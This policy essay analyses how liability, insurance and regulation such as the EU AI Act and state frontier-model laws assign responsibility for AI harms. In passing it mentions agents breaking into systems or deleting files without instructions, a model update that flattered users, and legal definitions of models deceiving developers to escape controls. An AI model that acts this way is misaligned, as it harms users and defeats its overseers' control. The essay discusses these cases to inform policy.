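The same day, the cognitive scientist and AI critic Gary Marcus supported holding AI companies liable but objected to using liability as an argument against regulation (*Liability, regulation, and AI's new false dichotomy*, 2026). He pointed out that aviation has both and doubted that commercial flying would be safe without extensive regulation. Karen Kornbluh, a former White House technology official, added that cars, medicines and financial services also have government standards, compliance checks, incident investigations and liability. These examples fit Shavell's conclusion that liability and regulation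 usually work best together, though they do not prove that AI needs the same rules.

Marcus and Hawley argued about this at a Senate hearing in 2023. Hawley suggested letting people sue AI companies instead of creating an agency, because regulated industries tend to end up controlling their regulators. Marcus replied that litigation could take a decade or more, and Hawley asked whether that was really slower than Congress. Hawley had a point that Shavell's model leaves out, since it assumes the regulator is trying to minimise the total cost to society. Marcus's concern about delay was also reasonable, since Character Technologies was bankrupt before any court had decided whether its app was defective. Marcus writes that Hawley now supports both liability and regulation.

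Existing law may also have gaps. According to Stanciuc, Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, warned that an AI agent might do something that would be a crime if a person did it, "and yet no one could be liable under current law". The main American law against hacking, for example, requires proof of intent, which is hard to establish when an agent breaks into a system without instructions. In *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, Eastland (2026) adds that few precedents address how careful developers must be or how to divide responsibility between them and the businesses that use their agents.

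If Weil is right, some acts carry no liability, so liability creates no incentive to prevent them. Congress would then have to pass a new law before it could rely on liability for those acts. Of the two bills already before it, Representative Trahan's draft would make developers liable even if they had taken reasonable care, while the Hawley–Murphy bill would penalise those who fail to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking abilities.

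The administration did not rely entirely on lawsuits either. On 9 October, its AI task force told companies to disclose incidents immediately, a requirement that applies whether or not anyone sues. Kahn (2026), in *Strict liability is gaining traction*, calls this the closest the administration had come to a mandate for AI companies.

### Would strict liability hurt open models and independent developers?

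Kahn compares strict liability for AI to the rule in many places that a tiger's owner is responsible for anyone it hurts. But Kahn warns that it might not work for AI, and that it might discourage open models and push AI companies into their customers' businesses.

The worry about open models is that a company that publishes weights cannot control what others do with them and usually earns nothing from their products. If it had to pay for every resulting injury, it might stop publishing. One reply is that this is how strict liability ought to work. A model that does more harm than good should stay unpublished, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has warned that powerful open models will bring a "tidal wave of cybersecurity problems". (His company also competes with those models.)

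That reply is incomplete, because the publisher would pay for the harm but receive little of the benefit. Suppose an open model brings hospitals and small businesses benefits worth 100, causes harm worth 30, and earns its publisher 5. Society gains 70 from the release, but a publisher that had to pay for all the harm would lose 25 and so would keep the model private. Lawmakers could reduce this problem by exempting non-commercial publishers, as the EU's Product Liability Directive does, or by limiting strict liability to particularly dangerous abilities. Either approach would leave some victims without a company to sue.

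The other worry is that a provider liable for its customers' mistakes may prefer to build products like the medicines app itself, so that it controls the instructions and keeps the profits. Independent developers would lose business, and a few companies would own more of the industry.

A provider has cheaper ways to limit this risk. It can charge more for medical uses, inspect customers' safety measures, or require customers to carry insurance. Lawmakers can also limit the provider's strict liability to defects in the model and leave the developer responsible for its own design. Some providers are already moving into their customers' markets without any such rule. A company that makes both the model and the product can sometimes fix faults faster, as OpenAI did with the update that made its model flatter users. The Grok case shows the danger of having no independent company to object.

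### Harms nobody foresaw

Prevention depends on somebody recognising a danger in time. Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, argues that even with sophisticated lists of risks, people cannot reliably predict harms that emerge only in real-world use. Nobody can meaningfully quantify the probability of some of these harms. Tran thinks responsible AI researchers have focused too much on prevention and should focus more on compensation and responsibility after harm.

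OpenAI's safety tests for its flattering update, for example, did not track sycophancy, and a regulator that had written a list of required tests a year earlier might have missed it too. Strict liability gives a company a reason to look for dangers that no rule mentions, because the company must pay for the harm they cause.

But this is an argument against relying on prevention alone, and many harms, such as those from false medical answers, are easy to foresee. Negligence claims also usually depend on foreseeability, so they are weaker when the harm was a surprise. If nobody could have imagined a danger, the threat of liability can't have led to a specific precaution against it, though it might have encouraged more testing or a slower launch.

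Rules that allow for learning can help. Tran describes regulatory sandboxes, in which companies test products under a regulator's supervision so that both can find problems on a small scale.

Compensation can be hard to obtain when a supply chain crosses borders. Tran gives the example of a company in Southeast Asia that builds a medical chatbot on an American open model. If the chatbot gives dangerous advice, a local court may be able to hold the company responsible, but the law is unsettled on whether the foreign provider is also liable.

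### Harms nobody can undo

Money can replace lost income, but it can't bring back a dead child or remove an intimate image from every computer that has a copy. Liability is still useful in such cases if the prospect of paying makes companies careful, but this deterrent is limited because a company can't lose more than it owns.

Suppose a provider worth $1 trillion is about to release a model with a 1% chance of causing $20 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $200 billion, but the provider can lose at most $1 trillion, so its own expected loss is only $10 billion. A $50 billion precaution that removed the danger would be worthwhile for society, but the provider would expect to lose less by skipping it. There is also a 99% chance that the release would cause no damage, leaving nobody to compensate.

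Extinction is the extreme case because it would leave no courts or plaintiffs. The people who run AI companies have a personal reason to be careful, since they would die too, but they would bear only a tiny share of the total loss. Hubinger's 10% is an upper limit on one researcher's guess, but even a much smaller chance would make Bessent's position hard to defend for this risk, because a company cannot "take responsibility" after killing everyone.

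Any company can slow down by itself, as Bessent says, but it may lose customers to competitors that don't, and the danger may then come from one of them. A rule that binds every company in a country removes this disadvantage among them, though foreign competitors could carry on.

The argument from irreversible harm also has limits. Regulators can't use it to determine which precautions work, and requiring a useless one wastes money. Delay can cause irreversible harm too, since patients may die without a treatment that the delayed model might have helped to find. The case for prevention is strongest when the possible harm is enormous and the decision is hard to reverse, as with publishing the weights of a model with dangerous abilities.

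### Resilience

Society can also prepare to withstand accidents that neither rules nor lawsuits prevent. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, call for a broad range of defences against AI risks and consider resilience the most neglected. They think alignment, the effort to make models behave as people intend, is only one of these defences.

A hypothetical business uses an AI agent that has a 20% chance of deleting files worth 100. Limiting what the agent may do costs 10 and cuts the chance of deletion to 5%. Keeping backups, which adds resilience, costs 4 and cuts the loss from a deletion to 40.

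| Measures | Cost | Expected loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Limit the agent | 10 | 5 | 15 |
| Keep backups | 4 | 8 | 12 |
| Both | 14 | 2 | 16 |

Backups alone are the cheapest choice. Once the business has them, limiting the agent costs 10 but saves only 6, so it is no longer worthwhile. With other numbers, both measures could be worthwhile, but the best amount of prevention still depends on how well people can cope with a failure. Backups also help when a different model, a criminal, or a broken disk causes the failure.

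Liability can weaken potential victims' incentive to prepare for harm. Shavell points out that people who expect full compensation have no financial reason to protect themselves unless courts reduce awards to careless victims. The manager in Nguyen and colleagues' experiment who ignored advice to keep backups is an example of a careless victim.

Resilience may matter most for the disasters that AI companies expect. Kahn cites an Axios report that executives at OpenAI and Anthropic consider a major incident inevitable and have privately planned for the political backlash that would follow. They think the most likely incident is a cyberattack that cuts off banking, the internet, electricity or water. A water company that can run its pumps by hand is safer whichever model the attackers use, including an open model that nobody can recall. But the water company has to pay for that preparation,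 although it did not create the danger. Resilience also does little for a rejected job applicant, who has no comparable backup, and it would not help after human extinction.

### When would insurers make AI safer?

Insurance could solve part of the problem of companies that can't pay, but the medicines developer with assets of 60 has no financial reason to buy full cover voluntarily. Without insurance or the drug check, it expects to pay 12 (20% of 60). Full insurance at a fair price would cost 20 without the check. With the check, the insurance would cost 5 and the check 10, for a total of 15.

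If the law required full insurance, the developer would add the check only if the insurer could verify it. The insurer would then lower the premium from 20 to 5, so the developer would save 15 by spending 10. If the insurer couldn't verify the check, it would have to charge the same premium either way, and the developer would save nothing by adding it, whereas without insurance it would have saved 9. Economists call this weakening of care "moral hazard". Insurance also doesn't solve the problem of victims who don't sue. If only half of them sue, the check reduces a fair premium by just 7.5, less than its cost of 10, so the developer still declines it.

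*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) gives two conditions for insurers to reduce harm overall. First, something such as limited assets, competition for customers, overconfidence, or the hope of a government bailout must be making companies less careful than they should be. Second, insurers must improve safety more than moral hazard reduces it. They can monitor customers, charge riskier ones more, make them pay part of each loss, refuse cover to those without basic safeguards, and fund safety research. But insurers have sometimes charged too little to win business, or encouraged customers to comply superficially and hide information.

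Trout expects insurers to help most with catastrophic accidents that hurt people other than the company's customers. Companies already have some incentive to protect their customers, who can switch to another app if they know one is dangerous, but a person whose bank account is emptied by someone else's AI agent had no say in which agent was used.

Trout suggests a narrow legal requirement for the leading AI developers to insure against catastrophic risks, which ordinary policies usually exclude. A specialised insurer would cover these few companies. Ideally, they would own it jointly, which would give each of them a stake in the others' precautions. Trout would not let a developer meet the requirement through an insurer that it alone owns, since that would transfer no risk to anyone else. Trout works for an AI insurance company, though the company did not fund the research.

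Application developers probably need a more ordinary kind of insurance. Their accidents are smaller and more frequent, so insurers can learn from past claims. Tran notes that major insurers are already testing policies for losses caused by chatbots' false answers. However, thousands of developers may rely on the same model, so one faulty update could lead them all to file claims at once.

Insurance against a catastrophe that has never happened is much harder to price, and the losses could bankrupt the insurer as well as the developer. Tran explains that governments sometimes cover losses from nuclear accidents above what private insurers can pay. A similar arrangement for AI would help victims, but developers would again have less reason to prevent the worst accidents if they expected the government to pay for them.

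## Whom should preventive rules bind, and whom do they bind now?

A legislature that wants to require precautions has to decide whether to bind the model provider, the application developer, or both. The choice matters because each company adjusts to what the law requires of the other. In theory, a rule that binds only one of them can leave a product less safe than no rule at all.

### How a safety rule can backfire

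Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, describe a game with two companies. The model provider moves first and raises the safety of its model from zero to a level *g*. The application developer then raises it to the product's final level, *s*. Each company's cost is the square of the safety it adds, so early improvements are cheap and later ones are expensive. A safer product earns more, and the companies share the revenue. If revenue equals *s* and they split it equally, their profits are:

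Provider: ½*s* − *g*²

Developer: ½*s* − (*s* − *g*)²

Without rules, each company adds safety until a little more would cost as much as its half of the extra revenue. Each adds 0.25, so the product's total safety is 0.5. Each company earns 0.1875, which is 0.25 in revenue minus 0.0625 in costs.

Suppose the law then requires the developer, and only the developer, to ensure safety of at least 0.49. The product already meets this requirement, but the rule causes safety to fall from 0.5 to 0.49. The provider now knows that the developer must reach 0.49 with or without its help, so it does nothing. This saves the provider 0.0625 and reduces its revenue by only 0.005. The developer has to do all the work at a cost of 0.2401, which is just less than its revenue of 0.245, so it stays in business.

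A lower floor can do more damage. The table applies the formulas to several rules, always with an equal split.

| Minimum safety level | Provider raises safety to | Final safety | Provider earns | Developer earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
| Developer 0.38 | 0 | 0.38 | 0.19 | 0.0456 |
| Developer 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.0049 |
| Developer 1 | 0.293 | 1 | 0.414 | 0 |
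| Provider 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.3125 |
| Provider 0.5 and developer 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Any floor between 0.375 and 0.5 on the developer alone makes the product less safe. Below 0.375, the provider earns more by investing as before, so the rule changes nothing. Above 0.5, safety rises, but the provider does only enough to keep the developer in business, and the developer makes no profit.

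With floors of 0.5 for the provider and 1 for the developer, safety doubles and both companies earn more than they did without rules. They could have agreed to these levels themselves, but once the provider had reached 0.5, the developer would earn most by breaking the agreement and adding only 0.25, which would leave the provider with 0.125. The provider can foresee this, so it invests less from the start. Rules that bind both companies solve the problem, and Laufer and colleagues suggest this may be why some companies ask for regulation. A contract might also work if a court could measure safety well enough to enforce it.

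In Laufer and colleagues' own worked example, the companies agree on how to split the revenue after they learn the rule, and choose the split that gives them the largest joint profit. With a floor of 0.49 on the developer, the provider takes about 88% of the revenue and invests 0.245, but safety still falls to 0.49. Laufer and colleagues prove that some weak floor on the developer will backfire however the companies divide the revenue, as long as each gets a share. The range of harmful floors is wider when the provider's share is larger. In another example they computed, companies invest in performance as well as safety, one provider supplies three developers, and a floor on the developers alone makes two of the three products less safe.

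These results hold only if the provider is sure the developer will comply. If developers often ignored the rule, a provider that stopped investing would put its own revenue at risk. The developer must also be able to replace the provider's work. In the example, the developer can do this at the same cost, but a real application developer can't filter data the model has already learned from. Where the developer's work is a poor substitute, the provider must keep investing or lose its customer, so a weak rule does less damage.

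The game also assumes that customers pay for safety. If they didn't, neither company would invest in it without a rule, and even a weak minimum standard would be an improvement. The interview tool may be close to this case, because employers buy it but applicants suffer from its errors. A weak standard backfiring is a bigger worry when the buyers are also the people at risk.

The results are theorems and computed examples, with no data from real companies, so nobody knows how often rules backfire in practice. In the game, the developer can add safety or leave it unchanged, but real developers can also reduce it, which is one of the main problems with splitting responsibility. For example, fine-tuning audio models on harmless recordings made them answer harmful requests more often.

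### Three ways to deal with modified models

*On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) compares ways to handle that problem. It covers companies and individuals who modify somebody else's model, by fine-tuning it or by adding software that lets it use tools or act as an agent. Many organisations can do this. The number using Microsoft's service for accessing and modifying OpenAI's models grew from over 1,000 to over 18,000 during 2023. Modification can also make a model much more capable at low cost. In research the paper cites, fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training, and most of the techniques studied improved test results more than training with five times the computation would have.

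But they found surprisingly few verified cases of a modification causing harm. This may be because it is hard to prove that the modification was responsible, and because news reports rarely identify the model or mention whether anyone had modified it.

A government could put duties directly on those who modify models. They might have to register, update the provider's documentation, test the modified model, and report incidents to the provider. A regulator could then act against a dangerous modification without waiting for the provider. But it would have to supervise a large and varied group, including start-ups for which compliance would be especially expensive. Some would leave the market, and others would ignore the rules. Many would also lack the model access needed to find or fix problems.

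Alternatively, the government could make providers guard against what their customers might do. A provider might have to test how fine-tuning affects its safeguards, screen customers, watch for prohibited changes, or leave a safety margin for changes it expects. It might have to block fine-tuning that uses more than, say, 10% of the original training computation. This approach would keep the number of regulated companies small and build on what several providers already do. However, a cautious provider might forbid useful modifications or store its customers' conversations for long periods. A provider might also set up a subsidiary to do the fine-tuning that the law forbids it to do itself. Many of these measures would also be impractical for models with open weights.

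The government could also leave the duties as they are, publish voluntary guidance, and clarify how existing liability law applies. This would avoid burdening companies over harms that may never happen, but developers could ignore the guidance, and an injured person would still have to prove who was careless.

Williams and colleagues recommend starting with guidance for both providers and developers. When governments regulate providers, they should require providers to consider how others might modify their models. Governments should also watch for harm from modified models and be ready to regulate some of the people who make them.

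They sketch a test for deciding whom to include. The original model must already be regulated, and the developer must either have knowingly made a significant change to the model's safeguards or have another reason to believe that the modification could create an unacceptable risk. A warning from the provider or a large gain in a dangerous ability might be such a reason. Developers who meet the test would have to register and show that the modified model is still safe enough or that they have dealt with the new risk.

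This test would exempt most application developers, but it deals poorly with accidental damage. It would bind a developer who unknowingly weakened a model's refusals only if someone had given a warning, so it depends on providers to study the problem and tell their customers.

Starting with providers is consistent with the game in Laufer and colleagues' paper. In the table, a safety floor for the provider alone raised safety from 0.5 to 0.75 but left the provider worse off.

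### The law in December 2026

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that most efforts to manage the risks of advanced AI were still voluntary in February 2026, though a few jurisdictions had started to require some practices by law. The main jurisdictions are the European Union and four American states.

These laws use different names for the same companies. The EU's AI Act calls a model provider the provider of a "general-purpose AI model" and an application developer the provider of an "AI system". Colorado's "developer" is usually an application developer. In California, New York and Illinois, a "frontier developer" is a company that trains a very large model.

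| Law and party bound | Duties before harm | Duties after harm |
|---|---|---|
| **EU AI Act:** providers of general-purpose models | Document the model, inform developers who build on it, summarise the training data, and have a copyright policy | No general duty to report or repair |
| **EU AI Act:** providers of the most capable models ("systemic risk") | Also test the model, reduce serious risks, and protect it from theft | Report serious incidents and possible remedies "without undue delay" |
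| **EU AI Act:** application developers, for high-risk uses (from December 2027 or August 2028) | Manage risks, test accuracy, keep records, and make human oversight possible | Correct or withdraw the system, and report serious incidents, usually within 15 days |
| **EU AI Act:** deployers of high-risk systems (same dates) | Follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, and tell those affected | Stop using a dangerous system, report serious incidents, and explain certain decisions on request |
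| **California SB 53:** frontier developers (since January 2026) | Publish a report on each new model; the largest must also publish and follow a safety framework | Report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| **New York RAISE Act:** large frontier developers (from January 2027) | Register with the state and publish a safety framework | Report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
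| **Illinois SB 315:** frontier developers (from January 2027) | Publish a report on each new model; the largest must also register and, from 2028, publish a framework and hire an outside auditor each year | Report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| **Colorado SB 26-189:** developers of tools for important decisions (from January 2027) | Tell deployers about intended uses, known limits, types of training data, and important updates | Pay according to fault if a court finds unlawful discrimination |
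| **Colorado SB 26-189:** deployers of those tools (from January 2027) | Tell people that the tool will influence a decision about them | Explain a bad outcome within 30 days, correct wrong data, offer human review, and pay according to fault for discrimination |

The EU's new Product Liability Directive adds a duty to compensate people for some of these harms, and several American liability bills would too.

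### Who counts as a provider in the EU?

The AI Act is the only law in the table that covers model providers, application developers and deployers, but most of its rules for developers and deployers don't apply yet. The EU postponed them with the Digital Omnibus on AI, a set of amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. Most of the high-risk rules would have applied six days later. The rules for uses such as employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure now apply from 2 December 2027, according to National Law Review. Leaseurope's *New Application Dates for High-Risk AI System Rules* gives 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

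Model providers got no such delay. Their duties began in August 2025. When negotiators reached a deal on the amendments, Tech Jacks Solutions reported that the AI Office, the EU body that supervises these models, would still start enforcing those duties on 2 August 2026. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that the amendments gave the AI Office a wider enforcement role. Some transparency rules have also begun. *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, from Slovenia's communications regulator AKOS, lists 2 December 2026 as the deadline for older systems that generate audio, images, video or text to mark their output as artificial, as the Act requires.

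Under the delay, the interview company and the employer have another year before the high-risk rules apply to them. The speech firm may not have the duties of a general-purpose model provider, because European Commission guidelines from July 2025 give a model that only transcribes speech as an example of one too narrow to count as general-purpose. If it doesn't have those duties, neither the Act's rules for general-purpose models nor its rules for high-risk systems will bind any company involved in the interview tool until December 2027. The medicines app, by contrast, uses a general-purpose language model whose provider already has to document it. If the app counts as a medical device, the high-risk rules will not apply to its developer until August 2028.

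Under Article 25, a company becomes a provider if it puts its own name on someone else's high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. An employer that sets up a general chatbot to score job applicants would probably become a provider this way and take on all of a provider's duties. The chatbot's original provider would still have to supply information and technical access, unless it had clearly ruled out high-risk uses.

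Becoming the provider of a modified general-purpose model is much harder. The Commission's guidelines set the threshold at a third of the computation used to train the original. Fine-tuning typically uses less than 1% of that computation, so almost no application developer will reach the threshold. This spares thousands of small companies from rules designed for large ones. However, computation is a poor measure of risk, because even light fine-tuning can weaken safeguards.

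The Act's reporting rules cover more kinds of harm than the American ones. A "serious incident" can be a death, serious damage to health, property or the environment, disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights. Discrimination by an interview tool against speakers of a dialect could therefore count. The developer of a high-risk system normally has 15 days to report after learning of the incident, but only 10 for a death and two for a widespread breach or serious disruption of critical infrastructure. Deployers must tell the developer and the authorities about serious incidents they discover.

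### Three state laws about catastrophes

The laws in California, New York and Illinois apply to far fewer companies and harms. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and places its heaviest duties only on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. California uses the same two thresholds. *New York RAISE Act* (2026), from the news site The Paypers, reports that New York also applies the $500 million threshold and has opened registration.

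Both original training and fine-tuning count towards the Illinois computing threshold, so on one reading, anyone who fine-tunes a frontier model would become a frontier developer. But the definition also seems to require the company itself to have used that much computing power, which would exclude ordinary application developers. Even on the broader reading, a small developer's revenue would be too low for the framework and audit rules to apply.

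The Illinois law defines a "catastrophic risk" as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve help with weapons of mass destruction, a model evading control, or a cyberattack or serious crime that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight. Companies must report harm from such an event. They must also report deaths or injuries that result from a loss of control or from someone stealing or tampering with the model's weights. Finally, they must report when a model deceives its developer to escape controls in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke it.

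Neither the medicines user's hospital stay nor the rejected applicant's lost job would qualify. Claude's break-ins during security tests also seem to fall outside the definition, because nobody has reported that they killed or injured anyone. The threshold keeps minor complaints out of an office meant for disasters, but it also means the state may learn little from the smaller failures that come before a disaster.

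Illinois's 72-hour deadline starts when the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that a critical incident has happened. Like any deadline that runs from discovery, it doesn't give companies a reason to check their logs. Members of the public can also report critical incidents, but the state must review developers' reports and can choose whether to review the public's.

One minor provision could help people with ordinary complaints. The report that accompanies each new frontier model must include a way for a person to contact the developer. California has the same rule, but neither law requires a reply.

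Unlike the other two laws, the Illinois Act requires annual independent audits. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes Illinois as the first state to do so. The auditor and the developer can't have a financial interest in each other, and payment can't depend on the result. The developer must publish a summary and an edited copy of the auditor's report within 30 days. But the auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the Act's rules on frameworks and transparency, and the developer writes its own framework, so one that promises little could pass.

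The state fines are small for companies of this size. Illinois can impose up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and only the attorney general can sue. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, $1 million is 0.2% of that revenue. The AI Act allows fines on model providers of up to 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. In Laufer and colleagues' game, penalties are strict enough that everybody complies, which may be optimistic for the state laws.

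Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three laws are similar enough to form a national standard in practice, since companies will offer their largest models in all three states. Levi and colleagues instead see a growing patchwork of state laws. For frontier models, the first view seems more accurate, because a company can usually satisfy all three laws by following the strictest. Colorado's law is a clearer example of the patchwork.

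### Colorado moves from prevention to recourse

Colorado's 2024 AI Act would have required developers and deployers of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination, with annual assessments of a system's effects. The state replaced the act in May 2026, before it took effect. ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* explains that the new law drops both requirements after criticism that they would hold back innovation. The new law applies from 1 January 2027 unless a lawsuit by xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

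The replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, covers automated tools that influence important decisions about jobs, housing, education, loans, insurance, health care and public services. It sets no minimum level of accuracy or fairness. Most of its protections apply after a bad decision, and they could help the applicant whose words "managed a team of six" became "damaged a team of six".

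Before using the tool, the employer must tell applicants about it, which it can do with a prominent public notice. Within 30 days of the rejection, the employer must explain the decision and the tool's role in plain language, and tell the applicant how to ask for the tool's name, version and developer. The applicant can then have inaccurate personal data corrected, probably including the transcript. The law doesn't require the employer to correct a score, but the applicant can ask for a human review. The reviewer must have the authority to change the decision, and must consider the relevant primary evidence rather than simply accept the tool's output. In this case, the reviewer would presumably have to listen to the recording.

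The employer has to offer the review only "to the extent commercially reasonable", so the duty may be weak if it rejects thousands of people a month. Still, this gives applicants far better recourse than they normally have. The employer and the interview company must also keep records for at least three years, including version numbers where relevant.

The law usually won't cover the speech firm. A component maker counts as a developer if it designed or sold the component for use in such decisions, but not if a customer built it into a tool without its knowledge. General chatbots have a separate exemption if nobody intends them for important decisions and their terms of use prohibit that use. These exceptions protect providers from duties they couldn't carry out, but also give them a reason not to ask what their customers are building.

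If an applicant wins a discrimination case under state law, the court divides fault between developers and deployers. For example, if the loss is $50,000 and the court finds the employer 60% at fault and the interview company 40%, the employer owes $30,000 and the interview company owes $20,000. The interview company owes nothing if it had not intended, documented or sold the tool for the way the employer used it. The new law doesn't make either company pay the other's share, so if one is bankrupt, the applicant has to rely on Colorado's existing rules to recover that share.

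The interview company can't use a contract to make the employer cover its $20,000, because the law voids clauses that shift liability for a company's own part in the discrimination. It can still buy insurance. If the transcription error was the real cause and the speech firm isn't a "developer", the court may have to divide the fault between the employer and the interview company, though neither made the speech model.

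EPIC, a privacy campaign group, objects in *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* that many likely users of these tools are exempt and that individuals can't sue over violations of their new rights. Only the attorney general can enforce them. ArentFox Schiff puts the maximum penalty at $20,000 per violation. Until 2030, the attorney general must usually give a company 60 days to fix a violation before suing, if a fix is possible. The legislature gave the attorney general's department $46,190 for this work for the first financial year, assuming it would need 0.4 of an extra employee.

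### Federal promises and bills

The United States has no comparable federal law. On 29 September 2026, AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which contains voluntary commitments. (The administration uses "super intelligence" to mean all AI.) *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later. The largest providers could therefore have outside auditors a year before Illinois requires them, but breaking the commitments would not itself be illegal.

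Three proposals in Congress would go further. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up model evaluations, and let the government block dangerous models. All three would leave stronger state laws in place. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act contains no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models do unintended harm to third parties. Most of its measures would start only after 18 months. All three proposals mainly concern the companies that train advanced models, so they would do little about an application developer's mistakes.

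### What none of these laws assigns to anyone

No law in the table requires an application developer to pass a complaint to the model provider. Under the AI Act, an employer must tell the interview company about a serious incident, and the interview company must tell the authorities, but neither has to tell the speech firm. Colorado's law lets the applicant learn who made the tool, but not necessarily who made the model inside it. The speech firm could therefore keep selling a faulty model even after its customers, their customers and a regulator all know about the fault.

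No one has a general duty to repeat a model's safety tests after ordinary fine-tuning. The AI Act will require testing for high-risk systems, but shop chatbots and general writing assistants normally aren't high-risk. Their developers also probably won't reach the one-third threshold for becoming model providers.

No company has to find and replace faulty copies of an open-weight model, and none of the American laws in the table requires a hosting service to take down a model after someone discovers a fault.

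People harmed before anyone found the fault have the least protection. Employers in Colorado must explain each rejection when it happens. But if the interview company discovers a year later that a version of its tool misrecognized speech in certain dialects, nobody has to find the affected applicants, tell them, or rescore their interviews. The AI Act will require the company to correct the system and inform the employers using it, but not the applicants.
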